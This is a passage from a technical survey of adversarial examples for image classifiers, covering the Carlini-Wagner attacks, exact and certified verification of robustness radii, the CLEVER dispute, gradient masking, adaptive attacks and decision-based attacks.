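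The published code begins with c = 0.001 and multiplies it by ten after each failure until an attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. By default, it tries nine values of c in total, with up to 10,000 Adam steps for each.

The curved example from the previous section can serve as a test. Its score is s = a² + 2b − 1, the starting point is (1, 2), and a and b can be any real numbers, so the tanh substitution isn't needed. The attack minimises

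(a − 1)² + (b − 2)² + c · max(s, 0).

If c is too small for the minimum to reach the boundary, setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 1/(1 + c) and b = 2 − c. If c is large enough, the minimum lies on the boundary.

| Run | c | Where the minimum lies | Score there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | (0.999, 1.999) | 4.00 | Failure |
| 2 | 0.01 | (0.99, 1.99) | 3.96 | Failure |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0.91, 1.90) | 3.63 | Failure |
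| 4 | 1 | (0.50, 1.00) | 1.25 | Failure |
| 5 | 10 | (0.39, 0.42) | 0 | Success |
| 6 | 5.5 | (0.39, 0.42) | 0 | Success |
| 7 | 3.25 | (0.39, 0.42) | 0 | Success |
| 8 | 2.125 | (0.39, 0.42) | 0 | Success |
| 9 | 1.5625 | (0.39, 0.44) | 0.03 | Failure |

Strictly speaking, the network still predicts "yes" on the boundary. In practice, the optimiser's steps cross the boundary back and forth, and the code keeps the point closest to the original input that the network assigns to the target class.

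The successful runs end at the nearest boundary point, 1.69 from the start, whereas DeepFool stopped at 1.84. Unlike DeepFool, the penalty method measures distance from the original input throughout, so it can move along the boundary to a closer point.

This example is convex, so exact minimisation gives the same answer for every c above about 1.58. With a neural network, the objective has local minima, so the result can depend on c and on the starting point. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe restarting the search from several random points near the original image and keeping the closest adversarial example. Their published L2 code always starts from the original image instead.

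### Asking for more confidence

The finished L2 attack uses a slightly modified logit margin:

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once t's score equals the highest score of any other class. With a larger κ, it continues to fall until t's score exceeds that score by κ, so the attack finds an example that the network misclassifies with more confidence but that is farther away. In the linear example, κ = 5 requires the score to fall from 10 to −5, which takes a distance of 3, whereas the radius is 2. The upper bound of 3 is valid but 50% too high. Carlini and Wagner therefore used κ = 0 to measure distances.

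The effect of κ also depends on the scale of the logits, so the same κ can loosen the bound a lot for one network and hardly at all for another. If the logits are 100 times larger, κ = 5 adds only 0.01 to the distance.

### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. At first it may change every pixel. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f to estimate how much that change helped, and freezes the pixel that helped least at its original value. It then reruns the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time. When the L2 attack fails, the number of pixels in the last successful set is the upper bound. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them. Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel with the smallest change, but the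 resulting L0 distances were 1.5 times as high.

Like JSMA, this search is greedy and can miss the minimum. The linear example shows this if we require that neither a nor b be negative. The L2 attack lowers a by 1.2 and b by 1.6, which reduces the score by 3.6 and 6.4 respectively. The L0 attack freezes a because changing it reduced the score less. But lowering b alone, even to zero, leaves a score of 2, so the next run fails and the attack returns two changed coordinates. The L0 radius is 1, because lowering a alone to just under 0.67 changes the prediction.

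For L∞, Carlini and Wagner first used the largest change to any pixel as the distance term. This worked badly because the term penalizes only the pixel that has changed most. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, a step that reduces one change can let the other grow, and the search oscillates between them.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance term with a penalty equal to the total amount by which pixel changes exceed a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1, the largest change possible for a pixel. Each time the search finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. It stops when it can't keep every change below the threshold. On MNIST, the search has to lower τ about 20 times to reach the attack's average maximum change of about 0.13.

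Both attacks start with a very small c and double it until they succeed.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

All three attacks treat brightness as a continuous quantity, so Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value in the result to the nearest of the 256 levels in an image file. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. The repair never failed in their experiments, and their success rates are for the rounded images.

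Rounding matters most when the changes are small. On MNIST, an L2 distance of 1.36 spread evenly over 784 pixels would change each pixel by about 12 levels, so rounding makes little difference. On ImageNet, the L2 attack's average distance for the easiest target was 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, that is about a sixth of a level per value, and rounding cancels any change smaller than half a level. The changes are uneven in practice, but many must be small enough for rounding to remove.

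The published L2 code has no rounding step, so anyone who uses it to measure robustness has to round and repair the images separately. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding made the Carlini-Wagner attack fail on some images, because it moved examples that were just past the boundary back into the original class.

Rounding also weakens many other attacks. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that rounding reduced the success rates of 14. For eight of them, the gap between the success rates before and after rounding was more than 50%, and in one case the rate fell from 100% to 10%. Changing the settings did not help ten of the 14.

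### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. These are the average distances for the easiest target class (for ImageNet, the easiest of the 100 sampled), which give the tightest bounds on the untargeted radius. The JSMA figures come from whichever of its two versions did better.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
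|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0 | JSMA | 17 | 20 | Could not run |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | Iterated gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

The new attacks succeeded every time. In L2, DeepFool's average distance was about 1.6 times theirs on MNIST and five times theirs on CIFAR-10, so its bounds, the best available a year earlier, had been very loose. In 2017, researchers began computing exact distances to measure how loose the new bounds still were.

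On CIFAR-10, the much simpler iterated gradient sign method found closer L∞ adversarial examples than the new attack did, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones. The main advantage of the new L∞ attack was its reliability on harder targets. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the least likely class on ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image with an average distance of 0.01, while the iterated method succeeded on 98% with an average of 0.03.

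Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level, or about 0.004. That may be true of some images and targets, but the average distortions they report are higher, at 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for a random target and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the least likely one.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks also overturned an earlier observation about what networks learn. Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to turn an all-black image into images that a network classified as each of the ten digits, and reported that people could clearly recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, which needed smaller changes. None of the digits was recognisable, so the earlier shapes had come from changes that were not necessary for the classification.

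The extra accuracy took more computation. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the temperature that had given the strongest protection. Every earlier attack they tried failed, but their own L0, L2 and L∞ attacks each succeeded on 100% of the images.

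The L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse on the distilled networks than on the ordinary ones, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. The small difference doesn't prove even a slight gain in robustness, because upper bounds alone cannot show which of two networks is more robust.

Changing the loss was enough on its own to make L-BFGS, an older method, work on distilled networks. It had failed when it minimised cross-entropy through the saturated softmax, but it succeeded with the logit margin because the logits still had steep gradients. Carlini (2016) therefore asks users of *nn robust attacks*, the code release for the three attacks, to supply their model without its softmax layer.

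Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. Examples that barely cross one network's boundary often fail on another, so they raised κ, and at κ = 40 every example fooled the distilled network. These examples give valid but loose upper bounds for the distilled network, because a high κ places them well beyond the boundary. Carlini and Wagner recommended this test for any new defence, since it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

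In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), inventors of defensive distillation, accepted that attackers could now evade it, and blamed gradient masking and numerical instability. Their new version kept the temperature at 1 and added an extra class for inputs that look unlike the training data. On MNIST, it correctly classified or flagged many of the adversarial examples that JSMA and a single-step gradient attack produced with an L2 distance below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

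## From 2017: checking attacks against exact distances and proved lower bounds

In 2017, researchers began to compute exact distances for small image classifiers to find out how far the distances found by Carlini-Wagner attacks were from the true radius. They used verifiers, programs that either prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it.

### Turning an attack's distance into an exact one

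Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether any allowed input within distance δ of x receives a different prediction. If so, it returns one such input. Otherwise, it has proved that δ is a lower bound on the radius.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a complete verifier for networks of ReLU units. Once we know which units pass their input on unchanged and which output zero, the network is a linear function, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can decide whether a property holds. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states. To avoid trying them all, Reluplex starts from values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, then repairs those units one by one. It splits the problem into two cases at a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

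Repeated queries narrow down the radius. Katz and colleagues tested a network with 300 ReLU units from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. At one input, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.05 and 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025. The radius at that input is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this procedure to check the Carlini-Wagner attack. They began with zero as the lower limit and the attack's distance as the upper limit, and had Reluplex test the midpoint. They lowered the upper limit if Reluplex found an adversarial example within that distance and raised the lower limit if it proved there was none. They repeated this until the limits were less than 0.001 apart.

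The run below is illustrative. It starts at 0.042 and ends at 0.038, both average distances from their experiments, and assumes a true distance of 0.0378.

| Query | δ tested | Answer | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0.0420 |
| 1 | 0.0210 | No example | 0.0210 | 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | No example | 0.0315 | 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.0368 | No example | 0.0368 | 0.0420 |
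| 4 | 0.0394 | Example found | 0.0368 | 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | Example found | 0.0368 | 0.0381 |
| 6 | 0.0374 | No example | 0.0374 | 0.0381 |

The search reports the upper limit, about 0.038, because it found an adversarial example at that distance. The result can be too high by up to 0.001, or about 2.6% of 0.038.

The word "provably" needs a qualification because Reluplex rounds numbers. It uses floating-point arithmetic, since exact arithmetic would be far slower. Katz and colleagues monitor the accumulated error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, so the risk is that Reluplex wrongly reports that none exists.

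### How close the Carlini-Wagner attack came

Carlini and colleagues used a network small enough for Reluplex, with three layers of 24 hidden units. It classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They trained a second version on adversarial examples, chose ten test images, and attacked each image with each of the nine wrong classes as the target. That made 90 runs for each combination of network and norm, and 189 of the 360 runs finished. These are the averages for the finished runs:

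| Network | Norm | Runs finished | Attack distance | Exact distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The L1 runs were harder because Reluplex needed an extra ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels to represent the absolute values, and because the larger starting distances required more queries. Going from 7.55, the attack's average L1 distance on the ordinary network, down to a tolerance of 0.001 takes 13 queries instead of six.

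The paper's introduction says that the attack comes "within 12% of optimal", but this figure is an average, and in many runs the exact distance was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's. Where it was 40% lower, the attack overestimated the radius for that target by two thirds. For images of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact L∞ examples were 21% to 47% better than the attack's.

The L1 gap of about 6% comes only from the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues set aside the 35% gap on the ordinary network because only six runs finished. The 6% is an average of the gaps in individual runs. The two average distances, 6.44 and 6.36, differ by only about 1%, so the larger percentage gaps must have occurred mostly where the distances were short.

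### Why gradient descent missed the closer examples

Gradient descent stops at a local minimum, a point that no small step can improve, even if a closer adversarial example lies in another direction. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this by moving the original image slightly towards the exact example and starting the descent from there, after which the attack found that example. Small random moves did not help much, so the random restarts that Carlini and Wagner had described would probably have reduced the gap only a little on this network.

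An image with a large gap for one target often had large gaps for others. In the most extreme cases, the first steps led away from the closest example for most targets. The 90 runs involve only ten images, so they are less informative than 90 independent tests.

### A defence measured with exact distances

The two networks also allowed a test of adversarial training whose result no future attack can overturn, because it compared exact distances. Under L∞, 35 runs finished on both networks. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.039 on the ordinary network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, about 4.2 times as far. (Carlini and colleagues call this a 423% improvement, but a distance 4.23 times as large is a 323% increase.) In seven of the 35 runs, however, adversarial training brought the nearest example closer, by 12.8% on average.

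The attack alone would have given nearly the same estimate of the improvement. Its average distance for the same 35 runs rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, and its gap to the exact distance was about 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the adversarially trained one. The training had therefore moved the nearest adversarial examples farther away, not just made them harder for one kind of search to find.

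The results from the 35 runs probably overstate how much the defence helps, though. Over all 90 runs, the attack's average distance rose only 3.5-fold, from 0.063 to 0.219.

### How far the finished runs generalise

Reluplex tended to finish when adversarial examples were close to the original input. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the 38 finished runs and 0.063 in all 90, which implies about 0.078 in the 52 that timed out. The gap in those 52 runs is unknown. Carlini and colleagues report an average gap of 6.0% for all 90 runs, but this understates the true gap because, for unfinished runs, it uses the closest example found before time ran out.

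Results on two other small networks suggest how much the figure can vary. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with Reluplex on 100 MNIST images, using a random target for each. On a network with two layers of 20 units, the average L∞ distance was 0.0806 for the attack and 0.0777 for Reluplex, so the attack's was 4% higher. With three layers, the averages were 0.0811 and 0.0682, and the attack's was 19% higher. An average error of 12% is thus plausible for networks of this size, but researchers can't use it to correct attack distances on other networks.

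### Mixed-integer programming

To check larger networks, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the search for the nearest adversarial example in a form that commercial optimisation software can solve. A mixed-integer program minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let z be a ReLU unit's input, y its output, and l and u limits such that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

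y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be zero. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. The program then minimises the distance to the original image while requiring the network to predict another class. The L1 and L∞ distances need no further whole-number variables, while the L2 distance makes the objective quadratic.

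The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy, and then splits the problem into cases where necessary. A unit needs no variable a if its input is always positive or always negative within the region under study, so Tjeng and colleagues look for tight limits l and u. They start with a fast, rough method and use a slower one only on units whose state is still uncertain. On one MNIST network, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, but 77 minutes when they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit.

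They used the verifier to count the adversarial examples that projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, had missed. The table covers four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to be robust at a different L∞ budget. The last column leaves out images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

| Budget | Errors without attack | Errors under attack | Exact errors | Share of vulnerable images missed |
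|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The attack starts from a random point within the budget and succeeds only if the gradient leads from there to an adversarial example. If an image's radius is only slightly below the budget, few starting points are likely to work. In a test with one random start per image, the success rate fell sharply as the radius approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many images have radii just below the budget. The network would look robust when tested with this attack but would still be vulnerable within the budget.

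### Network size

By 2019, the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassified 73% of the images even without an attack. Its training had also made it unusually easy to verify, because on average only about 1,900 units could change state within the budget.

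The number of units that might change state predicts the running time better than the total number of units. Of two MNIST networks with 4,804 units each, one had 121 units that might change state and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. This may help explain why Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network, which puzzled Carlini and colleagues. They had counted the units that differed between an image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. But a verifier has to account for every unit that could change anywhere within the distance tested.

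Networks with ordinary training were much harder to verify. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran the mixed-integer verifier on an MNIST network with just 200 hidden units, allowing an hour for each problem. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, they could establish only that the error rate under attack was between 53% and 94%.

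### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues represent each variable by an input close to 0 (false) or 1 (true), and replace "not r" with 1 − r. A ReLU unit then computes, for each clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃,

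1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, this is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Extra units rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1.

Approximating the radius is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true L1 radius for every ReLU network with n neurons. Here o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, and ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list.

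The theorem also limits attacks. If a fast attack always found an example within, say, twice the radius, then half the distance to that example would be a lower bound within a factor of two, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem covers only the L1 norm and worst-case networks, so an attack could still come close to the radius on the networks people actually use, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did on small ones.

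### Lower bounds from straight lines

An incomplete verifier is faster because it may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. If the input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, then

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Fast-Lin works through the network layer by layer, computing l and u for each unit and replacing uncertain units with these lines. This gives a linear function of the original input that never exceeds the margin. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives the function's smallest value within distance ε. If that value is positive, no adversarial example exists within ε. Bisection finds the largest ε for which the proof works.

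For an example with one input, let the margin be

g(x) = 3 − 2x + max(0, x),

and let the original input be x = 0. For positive x the margin is 3 − x, and for negative x it is more than 3, so the radius is 3. Within distance ε, the ReLU's input lies between −ε and ε, so Fast-Lin's lower line is x/2. The margin is therefore at least 3 − 1.5x, which stays positive for every ε below 2. Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 2, which is valid but a third too low.

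CROWN, another 2018 method, lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. In this example, a lower line with slope 1 gives a margin of at least 3 − x and certifies the full radius of 3, while one with slope 0 would certify only 1.5. Salman and colleagues report that being able to choose the slope generally gives CROWN better results than Fast-Lin.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex on two small networks. Fast-Lin certified average L∞ distances of 0.031 and 0.023, while the exact distances were 0.078 and 0.068. Its lower bounds were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the attack's upper bounds were at most 19% too high. On a network with three layers of 1,024 units, which was too large for Reluplex, the attack's average distance was nearly seven times Fast-Lin's.

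Salman and colleagues tested whether better lines would close this gap. They showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN and many related methods all replace each layer's nonlinear step with a convex region that contains it, and they computed the best result possible with this approach. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. For ten MNIST images, on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the lower bounds on L∞ distance were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from projected gradient descent. The gap was 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10, and less than 1.5 times on MNIST networks trained to suit this kind of proof. The best possible bounds were only slightly better than those from a much faster method.

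Such a gap could come from a weak attack, a weak proof, or both. Exact verification showed that weak proofs caused much of it, at least on one adversarially trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.1. The attack produced errors on 15.9% of images. The mixed-integer verifier proved that the true error rate was at most 34.4%, while the best relaxation could prove only that it was at most 61.6%. So for at least 27% of the images, the network was robust but no method of this family could prove it.

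The relaxation is loose partly because it treats units separately, which allows combinations of values that no input could produce. Errors in early layers also loosen the limits in later layers. Salman and colleagues suggest combining relaxation with splitting into cases, as complete verifiers do. A later section covers how researchers have adapted lower bounds of this kind to text models.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the same linear bounds to prove a weaker guarantee, that random noise leaves the prediction unchanged with a probability of at least 99.99%. It certified noise up to about 75% larger than CROWN could. The larger distance is not a lower bound on the radius, because the remaining 0.01% of cases may include adversarial examples.

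### CLEVER and the dispute over sampling

For networks too large for these proofs, Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER. It starts from the lower bound described in the first section, the margin divided by a limit on how fast the margin can change. The difficulty is finding that limit, because the steepest point near an image could be anywhere. CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a set distance of the image, compute the length of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest value.
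2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 largest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this type of distribution under certain conditions when there is an upper limit.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the steepest slope, and divide the margin by it.

The theorem behind the lower bound requires the true maximum slope. If the estimate is too low, the score can exceed the radius, just as dividing by 4 instead of 5 did in the linear example. A good statistical fit does not prevent this, because the samples may have missed a small, steep region.

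Weng and colleagues' own results include such failures. On the ImageNet network Inception v3, with the least likely class as the target, the score was larger than the L2 distance of an adversarial example for 25% of images, so it cannot be a lower bound for those images. Weng and colleagues noted that the differences were fairly small, and on two other ImageNet networks this happened for at most 4% of images. But on a small CIFAR-10 network, with the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the attack's average distance was 0.262.

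Elsewhere the scores were reasonable estimates. On the two small networks with exact L∞ distances of 0.078 and 0.068, CLEVER averaged 0.043 and 0.039, closer to the exact distances than Fast-Lin. But on a large network, nobody can tell whether a particular score is too high without an exact distance or an adversarial example closer than the score.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a step to an ordinary, fragile network that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness. The output is then constant except at sudden jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER therefore estimates that the network is highly robust, although such fine rounding barely changes its predictions.

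A function with jumps has no maximum slope, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. The function then has a maximum slope, but samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. He added that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect unintentionally, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Six months later, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in reply, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can round the image when computing the output but compute gradients as though rounding left it unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two added steps that block gradients (coarser colours and JPEG compression). Neither step made the network look more robust. With the second most likely class as the target,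 the average CLEVER score fell from 0.142 for the original network to 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with compression.

This answers the rounding example, but only for users who know which step is blocking the gradients and have a suitable replacement. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might work in that case. The reply does not show that random samples will find the steepest point in other networks, so CLEVER remains an estimate. A high score, like a failed attack, may mean either that a network is robust or that its gradients are misleading.

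## 2018 to 2026: when a failed search is mistaken for robustness

Goodfellow used rounding to show how sampled gradients can mislead CLEVER. Rounding defeats gradient attacks in the same way, as a model with a single input x illustrates. The model computes the score x − 0.55 and predicts "yes" if the score is zero or more and "no" otherwise. At x = 0.83 the radius is 0.28. The score has a slope of 1, so a gradient attack lowers x until it crosses the boundary and reports a distance just above 0.28.

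Now suppose the model first rounds x to one decimal. Inputs from 0.75 to just under 0.85 all round to 0.8 and get a score of 0.25, so the slope is zero at 0.83, as it is everywhere except where the rounded value changes. Inputs of at least 0.55 still round to 0.6 or more, and smaller inputs round to 0.5 or less, so rounding changes no predictions and the radius is still 0.28. But a gradient attack cannot leave 0.83, whatever its budget, and DeepFool's distance formula divides by zero. A search that also tries random jumps might land on 0.2 and report a distance of 0.63. This is a valid upper bound, but it is more than twice the radius and makes the rounded model look more robust than the original.

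This is gradient masking, which had also made defensive distillation look effective. An attacker who can see the scores can often recover the slope by comparing points that are farther apart. In the example, the scores at 0.73 and 0.93 are 0.15 and 0.35, so the slope is again 1.

### Three kinds of spoiled gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each claimed, without a proof, that its method withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. In seven of the nine, the design of the defence itself spoiled the gradients, in one of three ways:

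| Kind of gradient | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with jumps, or numerically unstable arithmetic | Run the model unchanged, but compute gradients as though the step were a similar smooth function |
| Random | Random changes to the input or the network at every run | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of network evaluations, each feeding the next | Search over a different variable, so that the gradient avoids the chain |

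The remedy for shattered gradients, which Weng and colleagues later used to repair CLEVER, is to replace the step that causes them with a smooth function when computing gradients. In the rounding example, this means treating the rounding step as having a slope of 1. The real model still makes every prediction, so any adversarial example the attack reports is genuine. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function for the predictions as well worked much worse or not at all.

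One defence with shattered gradients, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack cut this to 30%, while an adversarially trained model without the encoding kept 47%. The encoded model probably did worse because it had trained on examples from a weaker attack.

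Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and brought accuracy down to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, because a single wrong prediction from a random model may be luck.

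Defense-GAN shows the third remedy and its limits. Before classifying an image, it searches for a similar one that an image generator can produce, and it classifies that one instead. Computing gradients through this search is difficult, so Athalye and colleagues varied the generator's input and found adversarial examples among the images it produces. A perfect search would leave these images unchanged, but the real search alters them, so the attack failed. A second attack, which used the remedy for shattered gradients, succeeded on only 45% of images.

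Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the other six defences with spoiled gradients to between 0% and 9%, measured without added adversarial training. They could not reduce accuracy below the level claimed in the remaining two papers, both of which used forms of adversarial training.

They also listed results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A single gradient step does better than many.
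- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when the budget is unlimited.

The rounding example shows the last of these. With no limit on distance, an attacker could submit x = 0, yet the gradient attack finds no adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues warn that some cases of masking may show none of these signs, so their absence doesn't rule masking out.

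### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues advised anyone who proposes a defence to test it with an adaptive attack. They meant an attack designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the stated rules, such as the distance budget. A year later, Carlini and colleagues still wrote in their guidelines for evaluating defences that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect.

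By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, whereas almost none had in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 recent defences from three major conferences to see whether this had improved evaluations. Existing techniques were enough to reduce the accuracy of all 13 well below the published figures. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

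One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to destroy gradients. The network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many units on or off. The loss then jumps from one flat stretch to the next, much as in the rounding example. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, when combined with adversarial training, was 50.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each of 100 attack steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

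Masking can also be accidental. Another of the 13 defences passed its outputs y through log(exp(y)), which in exact arithmetic returns y unchanged. On a computer, this operation makes the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed the operation.

A third case involves a detector that rejects an input if random noise changes its logits too much. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises distortion, its examples lie so close to the boundary that noise often pushes them back across, and the detector rejects them. Projected gradient descent produces examples that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, which can also make them detectable. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a changed image whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's inventors had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught at most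 17% of the new ones, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

For a model with a detector, the radius must be the distance to the nearest input that the model misclassifies and the detector accepts. The detector may reject the closest point across the classifier's boundary, so the distance to that point may be less than the combined system's true radius.

No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

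### Searching with predicted labels alone

Some searches avoid masked gradients by never using a gradient. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted class. It starts from an input that the model already classifies differently from the original, usually an image of random noise, and works back towards the original. Each step has two parts:

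1. Move in a random direction while keeping the same distance from the original.
2. Move slightly closer to the original.

The attack keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it. If the model misclassifies far fewer than half of the moved images, the attack shortens the random move. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original image. Every image it keeps is an adversarial example, so the upper bound is valid from the start and tightens as the search goes on.

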